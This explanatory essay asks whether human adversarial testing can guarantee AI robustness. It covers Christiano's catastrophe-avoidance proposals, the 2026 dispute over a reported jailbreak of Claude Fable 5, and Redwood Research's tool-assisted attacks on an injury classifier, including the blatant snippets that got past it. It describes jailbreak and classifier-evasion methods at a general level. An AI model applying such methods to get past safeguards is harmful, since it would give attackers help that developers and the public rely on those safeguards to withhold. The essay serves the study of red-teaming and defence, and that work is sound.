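# Whether more human adversarial testing can guarantee the robustness of AI systems

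## Adversarial testing and where the question came from

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is a deliberate search for inputs that make an AI system fail. The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. The search can be done by people, by software, or by people using software. Developers test their systems this way before and after release, and they usually try to fix the failures that testers find. Since about 2016, AI safety researchers have argued over whether enough testing by people could ever justify a developer's claim that a system will not fail.

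### Average-case and worst-case performance

Developers usually train a machine-learning system on one set of data and test it on another. DeepMind (2019) pointed out in an article on bugs in learned models that this measures average-case performance, which is how well the system does across inputs like those in the test set. Worst-case performance is how well the system does on the input it handles worst, however rare that input is.

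Suppose a filter reads the messages people send to a chatbot and blocks requests for help with making a weapon. It classifies 99.99% of messages correctly, so it makes about one mistake on a test set of 10,000. Suppose also that all its mistakes involve requests worded in one odd way. The average is high because ordinary users hardly ever write like that. But someone who wants the forbidden help and is prepared to try a few hundred wordings may well find the odd one, and can then get past the filter every time. The 99.99% figure is still correct for the mix of messages it was measured on, but an attacker can send a different mix.

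In a large enough system, ordinary use can trigger some of the failures an attacker would look for. At the same error rate, a service that handles 100 million messages would misjudge about 10,000 of them.

A counterexample is an input that makes a system violate a property it is supposed to keep. One counterexample refutes the claim that a filter blocks every request for help with a weapon, but a million correctly handled messages don't prove it, because the filter may still fail on the next one. For chatbots, the property is usually that the system doesn't give dangerous help, and developers protect it with safeguards: training the model to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of how people use the system. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as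 biology, though the threshold for "most" varies between studies.

A report that testers found nothing means little until the attacker budget is known, since an afternoon of guessing and a thousand hours of expert work can both end that way. The attacker budget is the hours, queries, computation or money that an attacker may spend, together with the access the attacker has. An attacker who sees the filter's numerical score after each attempt can tell whether a change of wording helped, which is a large advantage over seeing only that the request failed. The cost to break a system is the budget needed to find a counterexample of a stated kind.

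In adversarial training, testers attack the system and collect inputs that seem to defeat it. Someone then labels each input, because an attacker who thinks a harmful request got through may be wrong about the harm. The developers retrain the system on the confirmed failures, and the testers attack the new version. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reasons that if the attacks sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs, then training on them pushes the model away from catastrophic failure. Nearly all of the dispute is about whether the attacks can cover that space sufficiently.

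### Learning with catastrophes

The modern form of the question comes mainly from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people would not accept it even once. Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Taylor et al. (2016) wanted similarly strict guarantees, of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and thought them essential wherever a small mistake could be disastrous.

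Ordinary machine learning has trouble here because a system that learns from its errors has to make them first. To get around this, Christiano introduced a judge, such as a quality analyst, who can look at a transcript (the record of what the system observed and did) and decide whether it is catastrophic. During training, developers can show the judge any transcript, including invented ones, so the work can start before the system acts in the real world. In deployment there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as immediate failure. Two numbers describe a training method: the probability of catastrophe, and the reward the system earns if no catastrophe occurs.

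The judge should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision in response to plausible observations that it ought to have been able to handle. Christiano also assumed that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the world does. A commenter on the post objected that this assumption is stronger than it looks. If the judge considers only outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environment will produce a disaster regardless of how the system acts. The assumption therefore requires either limits on the environment or a judge who assesses the decision as well as the result.

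With unlimited access to the judge, developers could solve the problem. Before each episode of real use, they would run the system in every possible environment. If any run ended in catastrophe, they would add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again. If the system is a competent learner, this process provably ends, because the number of corrections is at most the time the system needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. Once a search finds no catastrophes, none remain, because the search covered every possible environment.

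Nobody can run a system in every possible environment. The number of environments grows exponentially, which Christiano called the big problem with the procedure. He proposed a game instead, in which an adversary plays the part of the environment and wins if the transcript is catastrophic. Each win is added to the system's training data, and the adversary learns from both its wins and its losses. Once the adversary has failed to win a set number of games, the system moves on to a real episode.

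An exhaustive search that found nothing would prove that no catastrophe is possible. Replacing the search with an adversary makes the procedure practical, but the adversary's failure shows only that this adversary did not find a catastrophe. Christiano wrote of a "hope" that an adversary good enough at the game would stand in for the world, but he did not think the approach could work on its own.

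### Three routes to worst-case performance

In February 2018 Christiano returned to the subject and described three families of technique: adversarial training, interpretability (which he called transparency) and verification.

Christiano first limited the kinds of failure he hoped to rule out. He called a failure benign if the system meets a situation it cannot handle and behaves erratically, or in a way that serves an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system still behaves competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, but he was optimistic about malign ones. Most jailbreaks are benign failures under this classification because they serve an outside attacker, so his hope for worst-case guarantees did not extend to them.

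He thought adversarial training would probably leave some failures unnoticed, however hard people tested. He offered a toy model in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The twentieth failure then takes about twelve days to find and the thirtieth about 34 years, and each new failure takes about as long to find as all the earlier ones together. Real-world use is on a far larger scale than any testing programme, so it will expose failures that the testers never reached. The numbers are illustrative, and no one had measured such a curve, but they show how testers could find and fix real faults for years and still be a long way from the last one. His remedies all involved making the adversary's job easier, for instance by giving it information about the system's internal workings or letting it manipulate part of the internal computation directly.

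Interpretability means reading those internal workings to learn why a system behaves as it does. Christiano illustrated its appeal with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. If the aliens only watch behaviour, they may conclude that humans always solve the problems faithfully. Looking inside the humans' heads might reveal that they comply because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently given an opening. He thought malign failures in particular would be visible this way, because training makes a model capable only by shaping parts that do something during training. Any part capable of pursuing a bad goal competently should therefore be active on the training data, where people can study it. He also warned that developers who train away every fault they can see may end up selecting for hidden ones.

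Verification aims to produce a certificate, a mathematically proved statement that the system satisfies a specification (a precise statement of the desired property) on every input in a stated set. Christiano saw two obstacles. Proofs about large models are extremely hard to obtain, and it is unclear exactly what to prove, since nobody has a formal definition of catastrophic behaviour. He also related verification to adversarial testing, in which the adversary looks for one bad input. A list of all inputs, with a demonstration that the system handles each one well, would show that no bad input exists, but such a list is impossibly long. A proof can show the same thing in a manageable space.

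A commenter replied that an adversary with enough extra information might well find every failure, but that it would be very hard to *know* that it had done so. The word "robust" tends to blur this distinction. A system may have no remaining counterexamples even though its developers have no good argument for saying so, and a guarantee requires that argument.

By 2019 Christiano was using the term "worst-case guarantees". Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, set out the framework in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019). Its central notion is "acceptable" behaviour, which must be defined so that people can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average. Requiring the model to always behave acceptably must also not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is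 failing to do anything useful. The strict requirement therefore covers only a small part of what the system does, and average-case performance is good enough for the rest.

The framework also lets the adversary offer a pseudo-input, which is a description of a situation, because nobody can write out some dangerous future situations in full as test inputs. "An input that contains X" would qualify, but "inputs that would cause the model to want to kill everyone" would not, because no model could be trained to behave well under a description that already stipulates the bad behaviour. It should be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all suitable pseudo-inputs, and easy for the adversary to find any on which the model behaves unacceptably. The framework left open whether any scheme meets both conditions.

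### The high-stakes setting

Some uses of AI don't need worst-case assurance. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. When the system goes wrong, its developers collect the new data and retrain it, and little is lost in the meantime. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before the system can learn from new data, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, to the order of ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. Theorists can prove bounds of this kind for certain well-behaved (convex) training problems, but for neural networks Christiano argued only that something similar is reasonable to expect.

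If a single decision can lose everything at stake, ρ is as large as that whole amount. The bound then no longer rules out disaster, so good average-case performance is not enough.

Ziegler and colleagues call this the high-stakes setting and define it by a measure of average performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in deployment. They assume that during training some oversight process can recognise a catastrophe in any new example, but that it may be too expensive to run on every example. People might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs, but not hundreds of millions.

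Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million outputs. Testers who check 30,000 random outputs have about a 97% chance of seeing no failures, yet the system will fail around 300 times over 300 million outputs. Random checking is unlikely to catch such rare failures, which is the main reason for having testers search for them deliberately. Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, Ziegler and colleagues proposed two substitute measures: the failure rate on inputs that adversaries designed to cause trouble, and the difficulty of finding a new counterexample with a given style of attack.

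Deliberate search can also fail to find any catastrophic inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since tried to turn this into an estimation problem. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats the red team as a process that generates inputs. The goal is to estimate the probability that this process would produce a catastrophic input, even if it never has. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC plans to build an estimator that remains reliable against adversaries, then train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low.

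### Why the testers were people

Much of the research on adversarial training has dealt with image classifiers and has allowed the attacker to make only very slight changes to a picture. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so the correct label stays the same and a program can generate and score millions of attacks without human help. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research dropped the restriction to slight changes. They wanted a system that continued short stories without ever injuring a character, and their testers could write any text they liked.

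People had to judge the examples for that task because no program could. A sentence can imply a broken leg without using any word for injury, and a program that reliably recognised every such sentence would already be the filter the researchers were trying to build. People also led the attacks. Emily Dinan and colleagues had already used human-written counterexamples to strengthen a classifier for offensive language.

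Daniel Ziegler defended the choice in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). He said that researchers will at some point have to face tasks whose goal nobody can write down formally, and that in a study with an automatic referee they are tempted to consult it far more often than they could consult any real judge. He also described how much reliability the team wanted. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.9% is three. Academic work on resisting attacks typically achieved success on perhaps half the inputs, whereas Redwood wanted as many nines as it could get on ordinary inputs. With human judges, every step towards that goal takes somebody's working time, and the supply of counterexamples to train on is limited by what people can write and check.

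## What would count as a guarantee

A developer who calls a system robust may mean that testers found nothing wrong with it, or that no input could ever make it fail. So that readers can tell these claims apart, a guarantee must state the property the system is supposed to keep, the inputs covered, the resources an attacker is assumed to have, and the degree of confidence.

For the filter that blocks requests for help with making a weapon, a complete guarantee might be: "With 95% confidence, no attacker who spends up to 500 hours and sees only whether each message passes will find an English message of up to 200 characters that asks for help with making a weapon and gets past the filter."

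That sentence could be true but of little use. It doesn't cover messages in French, or an attacker who can see the filter's numerical score. The property also depends on someone judging whether a question about fertiliser is a request for help with a weapon, and two careful people may disagree. The 95% means that if developers issued many guarantees by the same method, about one in twenty would be wrong.

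### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

The weakest claim is that no one has found a counterexample so far. For the filter, this might mean that twenty testers spent a total of 500 hours writing weapon requests, and the filter blocked every one. This result covers only the inputs the testers typed.

A lower bound on the effort needed to break a system also covers people who haven't tried yet. For the filter, it would be the claim that nobody can get a weapon request through with less than 500 hours of skilled work, or the equivalent in queries or dollars. Testing supports such a bound only indirectly. If one tester gets through after 40 hours, that sets an upper bound of 40 hours for someone with that tester's skill and access. If twenty testers give up after 500 hours, they have shown only that the filter withstood the methods they used. Someone else may know a better method and need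 only an afternoon. Failed attacks therefore don't establish a lower bound unless the developer can also show that the testers were as good as anyone who will come later.

A bound on failure probability might be that fewer than 1 in 100,000 weapon requests gets past the filter. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 random trials with no failures. If the bound holds, an attacker who sends 1,000 requests of the kind sampled has at most a 1% chance of getting any of them through. Because it also limits an attacker's chance of success for a given amount of effort, this bound ranks above one that covers only the effort an attack takes. The ranking holds only while attackers send the kind of requests that the developer sampled, and an attacker who adjusts each message after a refusal soon sends a different kind. A developer may learn less about attackers from a tight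 bound on failures in ordinary traffic than from a modest but well-supported bound on the effort an attack takes.

The strongest claim is a certificate, a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The attacker's budget doesn't matter, because no amount of searching will find a counterexample in a set that contains none. The only remaining doubts are about the proof and the software that checked it. But the property and the set of inputs both need a mathematical definition, and nobody has one for "a request for help with a weapon". A developer might instead take 1,000 known weapon requests and prove that swapping their words for synonyms from a fixed list never gets any of them past the filter. That could cover billions of messages, but not a message that an attacker writes from scratch. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes a related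 point about ordinary software. A proof shows that a program conforms to its specification, but the specification may be incomplete or rest on a false assumption about the world.

### Has, will and could

Developers often argue that a system is safe because people have tried and failed to break it. The claim that a system is "safe against human-found counterexamples" can mean that no one has found a counterexample, that no one will find one within a given budget, or that no one could find one on any budget. The third meaning implies that no counterexample exists, because someone with an unlimited budget could try every input.

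The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that people can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a machine at his university that could multiply two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ (about 18 million billion) such multiplications. Each took the machine some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

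The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life. Its users still needed it to get any multiplication right, because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Testing a sample might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that no one could convincingly demonstrate the machine's correctness while treating it as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. He thought the only hope was to use its internal structure.

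A text filter is a much harder case. An alphabet of 100 characters allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of exactly 200 characters. An attacker also chooses messages to hit the filter's faults, whereas the multiplier's users had no interest in hitting its faults.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists several exceptions to Dijkstra's rule. If a function has few enough inputs, testers can try them all. They can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that the function is right for a whole class if it is right for one member, and test one member of each. Neither method works for the filter, because it has too many inputs and nobody knows how to divide them into such classes, since the filter may treat two messages differently even though they mean the same thing to a reader.

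Dijkstra's remark therefore shows that "no one could" can't be established when tests are the only evidence and there are too many inputs to try. It doesn't apply to "no one has", which only reports the test results. Tests can't prove "no one will, within this budget" either, because the next attacker may find an untested counterexample within the first hour. But this is a weaker claim than the one Dijkstra wanted to prove. He wanted every multiplication to be right, while a developer who claims that 500 hours won't be enough can admit that counterexamples exist and try to show only that they are hard to find.

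Evidence short of proof can support a claim like that, just as an opinion poll supports a claim about voters nobody interviewed. Polls work because pollsters draw people at random from the population in question. Testers and their attempts are not random samples of future attackers and attacks.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disagreed about what a reported jailbreak had shown. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. That model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect potentially dangerous requests and pass them to a less capable model.

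Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* later put the total testing time at thousands of hours, shared among the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff. Anthropic also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

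The property here was that no single method unlocks a wide range of help with cyberattacks. Anthropic claimed that no one had found such a method and that finding one would be expensive, though it gave neither a cost figure nor a confidence level. It expressly declined to claim that no one could find one.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities when its safeguards would normally have stopped it. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals everywhere, including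 Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A senior official told Politico, as relayed by IAPP, that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quoted a source familiar with the government's thinking, who complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and was "overly confident". The officials had some reason for alarm,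 because Anthropic had told the public that the safeguards were robust enough for general release, and within days outsiders had obtained answers that the safeguards usually block. There was also no agreed scale for judging how much that mattered.

Anthropic replied that the flaws in the Amazon report were minor and that weaker models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration.

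The company also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who runs Luta Security. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request about the code but answered another, of a kind that defenders make every day. The researchers then carried out several steps by hand. She did not consider this a bypass. Kahn (2026) reported her view that the technique was easy but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts had signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris said her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report, so their signatures are evidence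 of how much defenders valued the model but little evidence about the finding.

The government's reaction isn't good evidence about the finding either, because the government and Anthropic already distrusted each other and had clashed over military use of the company's models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

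### What the Amazon finding refuted

The finding did not refute the claim that no one had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic described the technique as narrow, and no published account of the report describes it as working across a wide range of attacks. The finding also did not show that a universal jailbreak would take little effort to find. If the technique counts as a bypass, the finding refutes the claim that no one could get past the safeguards at all, but Anthropic had never made that claim.

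Some officials may have wanted a guarantee. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts that the government insisted on guardrails nobody can bypass, and they note that many experts know of no way to build them. According to Sacks, the government demanded only that Anthropic fix one known bypass or take the model down.

Whether the Amazon researchers found a counterexample depends on exactly which property is being guaranteed. After access returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. The classifiers should block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find counts as low-risk, and the classifiers block much of it only as a safety margin. By that standard, most of what Amazon reported falls within the safety margin, and Anthropic had grounds for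 calling the jailbreak minor.

The exploit code is a harder case, because the list of things to block includes exploit development and makes no exception for exploits that other models could write. A critic could reasonably count that single output as a counterexample, although Moussouris's description suggests that people did part of the work. The list came out only after the dispute, so in June officials had nothing as precise to compare the finding with.

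A similar disagreement had arisen just after the launch, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and published screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's response that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. The company said a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The same screenshots could have counted as evidence of a failure under a stricter requirement that the model never continue after a refusal.

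Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with partners including Amazon. One of its measures is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month, assuming no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, even though the model's behaviour is identical, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. If developers define the property this way, their guarantee becomes easier to keep as other tools improve, even if they never change the system.

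The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which partly confirms Moussouris's warning that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

The 99% figure doesn't specify how many attempts an attacker can make. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic argues that whatever still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, so its assurance depends more on that claim than on the percentage.

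Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic still said it expected people to find more jailbreaks. So the government accepted something weaker than a guarantee that no one could jailbreak the model.

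### The argument from effort to guarantee

Anthropic did not present its thousands of hours as a guarantee. Anyone who thinks that enough testing could support one needs a way to get from "no one has found a counterexample" to "no one will, within this budget". The argument has three premises:

1. A long clean run, meaning a stretch of testing that finds no counterexample, shows that the remaining counterexamples are rare or costly to find.
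2. Repairing the failures that testers find leaves fewer counterexamples, and not merely different ones.
3. The testers can find whatever later attackers or deployment will meet.

If all three are true, developers can keep testing and repairing until they get a clean run of the length they need, so enough effort yields a guarantee. The guarantee would cover only the property the testers checked. For example, five hundred hours of searching for universal jailbreaks without finding one would not support a guarantee against narrow ones.

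The premise about clean runs concerns a single, fixed version of the system. Testers don't choose attacks at random, so a long run of failures is weaker evidence that few attacks work than a random sample of the same size would be. Twenty testers with the same training may spend 500 hours on variations of the same few ideas, in which case the later hours add little. A count of hours also leaves out near misses. Anthropic could truthfully report that no one had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but the UK institute's partial progress was a reason to think that someone might soon find one.

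The premise about repair matters because a clean run usually comes after many rounds of fixes, and each fix changes the system slightly. Retraining the weapon filter on an odd wording that defeats it may make it miss another wording it used to catch. If that happened every time, developers could repair the filter for years without making it any safer, and each round would look like progress because the known failures would be gone. Each fix also takes away some of the value of earlier testing. Anthropic spent thousands of hours before launch testing the safeguards as they stood before the new classifier.

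Even if clean runs are informative and repairs work, they show only what this group of testers can no longer find. Extending that result to everyone else, including people with better software and users whose requests no tester thought of, requires the premise about later attackers and deployment. Amazon was telling officials about its technique two days after Fable 5's release, and Anthropic had mentioned nothing like it in the launch announcement. The earlier testers may have missed it, or they may have seen the same behaviour and passed over it, since the result Anthropic reported from their work was about universal jailbreaks.

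## An experiment on human testers with and without tools

In 2022 Redwood Research had testers attack an AI system, repaired it, and had it attacked again, timing how long testers needed to find a counterexample before and after the repair. The study, by Ziegler and colleagues, used a language model that is tiny by today's standards, but it is still worth reading closely because it compared testers with and without software tools on the same system, both before and after repair. Surge AI, the data-labelling company that supplied many of the testers, described the original goal as 99.999% reliability.

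### The task

The system used a language model to generate a fourth sentence from three sentences of fan fiction. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that someone was injured in the new sentence. If the estimate was above a cut-off, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times. The researchers attacked and repaired only the classifier, which had 304 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

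An injury meant any harm to a person or an animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. The fourth sentence didn't have to describe the injury, as long as the most natural reading implied a new one or showed that an earlier one was worse than it had seemed. Paid labellers applied this definition to each snippet, which consisted of the three opening sentences and the fourth.

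The researchers set a very strict cut-off, rejecting any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. This also discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Raters preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality. Discarding good sentences did little harm because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Ziegler told Filan that he would not expect such a strict filter to be workable on a task with fewer good answers.

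### Three rounds of attack

The team trained the original classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each.

In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand. They could see the classifier's score for each snippet and could submit the snippet once its score fell below 5%. In the second round, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, reworded the handwritten snippets, and the team kept 12,514 rewordings that the classifier labeled harmless. In the third round, contractors used a purpose-built tool to rewrite existing violent snippets until the classifier no longer flagged them, which produced another 4,904.

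The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements in order of how much each would lower that score. The contractor still had to judge which replacements kept the injury in the text.

Only about 6,400 of the 18,910 submitted snippets were real failures of the classifier. Labellers found an injury in 46% of the handwritten snippets, 21% of the rewordings and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites.

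For the final comparison, the researchers trained four classifiers. The first used only snippets from ordinary stories, and each later one added the adversarial snippets from one more round. The researchers removed one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added, so all four classifiers trained on 166,210 snippets and a later one could not do better merely because it had more data.

### How long the testers needed

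The contractors then attacked the four finished classifiers over 14 days. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor to one classifier without revealing which. A rewrite counted as a success only if other contractors confirmed the injury. The time per counterexample was the total time spent divided by the number of successes, so it included failed attempts. In a smaller experiment, contractors attacked the original and final classifiers both with and without the tool. The table gives the average times, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

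| Classifier under attack | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training doubled the time that testers with the tool took to find an adversarial example, from 13 minutes to 26. For testers without the tool, the time rose by a factor of 2.2 (confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The tool cut the time by 35% against the original classifier and by 41% against the final one.

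These effects work against each other. Before the repairs, a tester without the tool needed 20 minutes to break the system. After three rounds of repair, a tester with the tool needed 26 minutes. If attackers get better tools while developers repair the system, most of the doubling can disappear, and the time needed to break the system rises by only 30%.

An earlier trial had made the tool look much more powerful. Ziegler and colleagues asked one contractor to attack a partly trained classifier. The contractor found a counterexample every 20 minutes with the tool and one in three and a half hours without it, a tenfold difference. The larger experiment found no average difference close to that size, so one person's results can be a poor guide to how long it takes to break a system.

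The researchers also ran each classifier on the snippets that contractors had written to defeat the others. The results help show whether repair leaves fewer counterexamples or merely different ones. The final classifier caught most of the snippets written to defeat its predecessors. Snippets written to defeat the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that its remaining faults were mostly old and that the repairs had introduced few new ones. This is good evidence that repair helps, but all of it comes from the same contractors using the same tool. Later studies of repeated repair have examined the same question in other systems.

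### Ordinary stories

The classifiers that were harder to attack did not fail less often in ordinary use. The team collected 100,033 new snippets without looking for violent ones, and labellers found injuries in 2,447 of them. The classifier trained on handwritten attacks missed three of these, and the other three classifiers, including the original, missed two each.

With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the error rate. But the researchers also compared the classifiers at looser cut-offs, where all of them miss more injuries, and again saw no meaningful difference. Ziegler told Filan that this was not very surprising in hindsight.

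The strict cut-off already let the original classifier filter out most injuries. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the story model's sentences contained an injury. The estimate fell to about 0.003% with the original classifier as the filter, and about 0.002% with the final one. The confidence intervals for these two estimates both reach zero and overlap almost entirely.

All four classifiers missed a snippet implying that a character had died in the past. The final classifier caught a death that the other three had missed, but it accepted a remark that someone "didn't look so good", which the others had rejected, so its total number of misses was the same as the original classifier's.

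A classifier that catches 99.999% of injuries misses one in 100,000, but this one missed two in 2,447, or about one in 1,200. Even if it had been good enough, the test was far too small to show it. As with the weapon filter, that would take about 300,000 trials without a miss, and each trial here needs an injurious snippet. At the rate of injury in these stories, labellers would have to read more than 12 million snippets to find that many.

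### How serious the remaining failures were

A classifier that misses only hints of injury is better than one that misses stabbings, even if both take equally long to defeat. To compare the severity of the injuries each classifier missed, one researcher rated ten successful rewrites per classifier from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity), without knowing which classifier each rewrite had defeated. The average ratings, which Ziegler and colleagues show only as bars on a chart, tend to be lower for the classifiers with more adversarial training.

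The worst snippet in each sample illustrates the difference. In the one used against the original classifier, a character looks at someone's hand and exclaims, "It's your only one!" In the one used against the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died.

Forty ratings by a single member of the team are weak evidence, and the contractors' instructions may explain part of the pattern. The contractors had to lower the classifier's score while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way was to make the injury vague. As the classifier improved, they had more reason to write borderline cases. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial snippets, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, labellers also could not answer "Unsure" for the final tests, so they labelled some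 doubtful snippets as injurious.

The low ratings might therefore mean that blatant counterexamples had become rare, or only that the contractors had stopped looking for them. An example in the paper's appendix supports the second explanation. One of the researchers spent about an hour with the tool and produced a snippet in which a character's heart explodes, killing him at once.

### The team's reassessment

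In September 2022, Ziegler published a reassessment of these results under the username dmz. dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, wrote that the tone of the team's first announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. The project had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and it had fallen "well short".

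Part of the reason was another blatant failure. After the paper appeared, Nate Thomas, one of its authors, used the tool to write a quiet garden scene that ends with the words "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", followed by some unrelated text. The classifier scored the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter. Finding the example took about 40 minutes.

That is longer than the contractors' average of 26 minutes, but the contractors were mostly finding borderline cases. Nobody timed a search for blatant failures in the original classifier, so the study cannot show whether adversarial training made them any harder to find. The time needed to find blatant failures matters more than the contractors' average to a developer who cares mainly about the worst failures.

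Thomas wrote the last sentence of the snippet partly by hand, and the story model would probably never have produced it. The researchers allowed such text on purpose because they wanted a classifier that would remain reliable even if a future AI system deliberately tried to fool it. The example therefore shows that the classifier does not recognise every clear injury, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the story model would injure a character in normal use.

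The team also found that the classifier had learned surprisingly little from the attacks. At a cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers had found injuries in about two-thirds of them. The strict cut-off made this hard to see, because the filter starts to reject a snippet if training raises its score from 0.1% to 1%, even though 1% is still a very low estimated chance of injury.

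The lack of improvement on ordinary stories fits a suspicion dmz had about the doubling, though the test was too small to settle it. Contractors had found a few simple tactics and used them repeatedly, and their snippets probably shared telltale signs. The classifier may have learned to flag text with those signs without getting better at recognising injuries in general. The same contractors would then need longer to fool it, because their usual tactics worked less often, while someone with a different approach might need no longer than before.

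### Why the team did not call it a negative result

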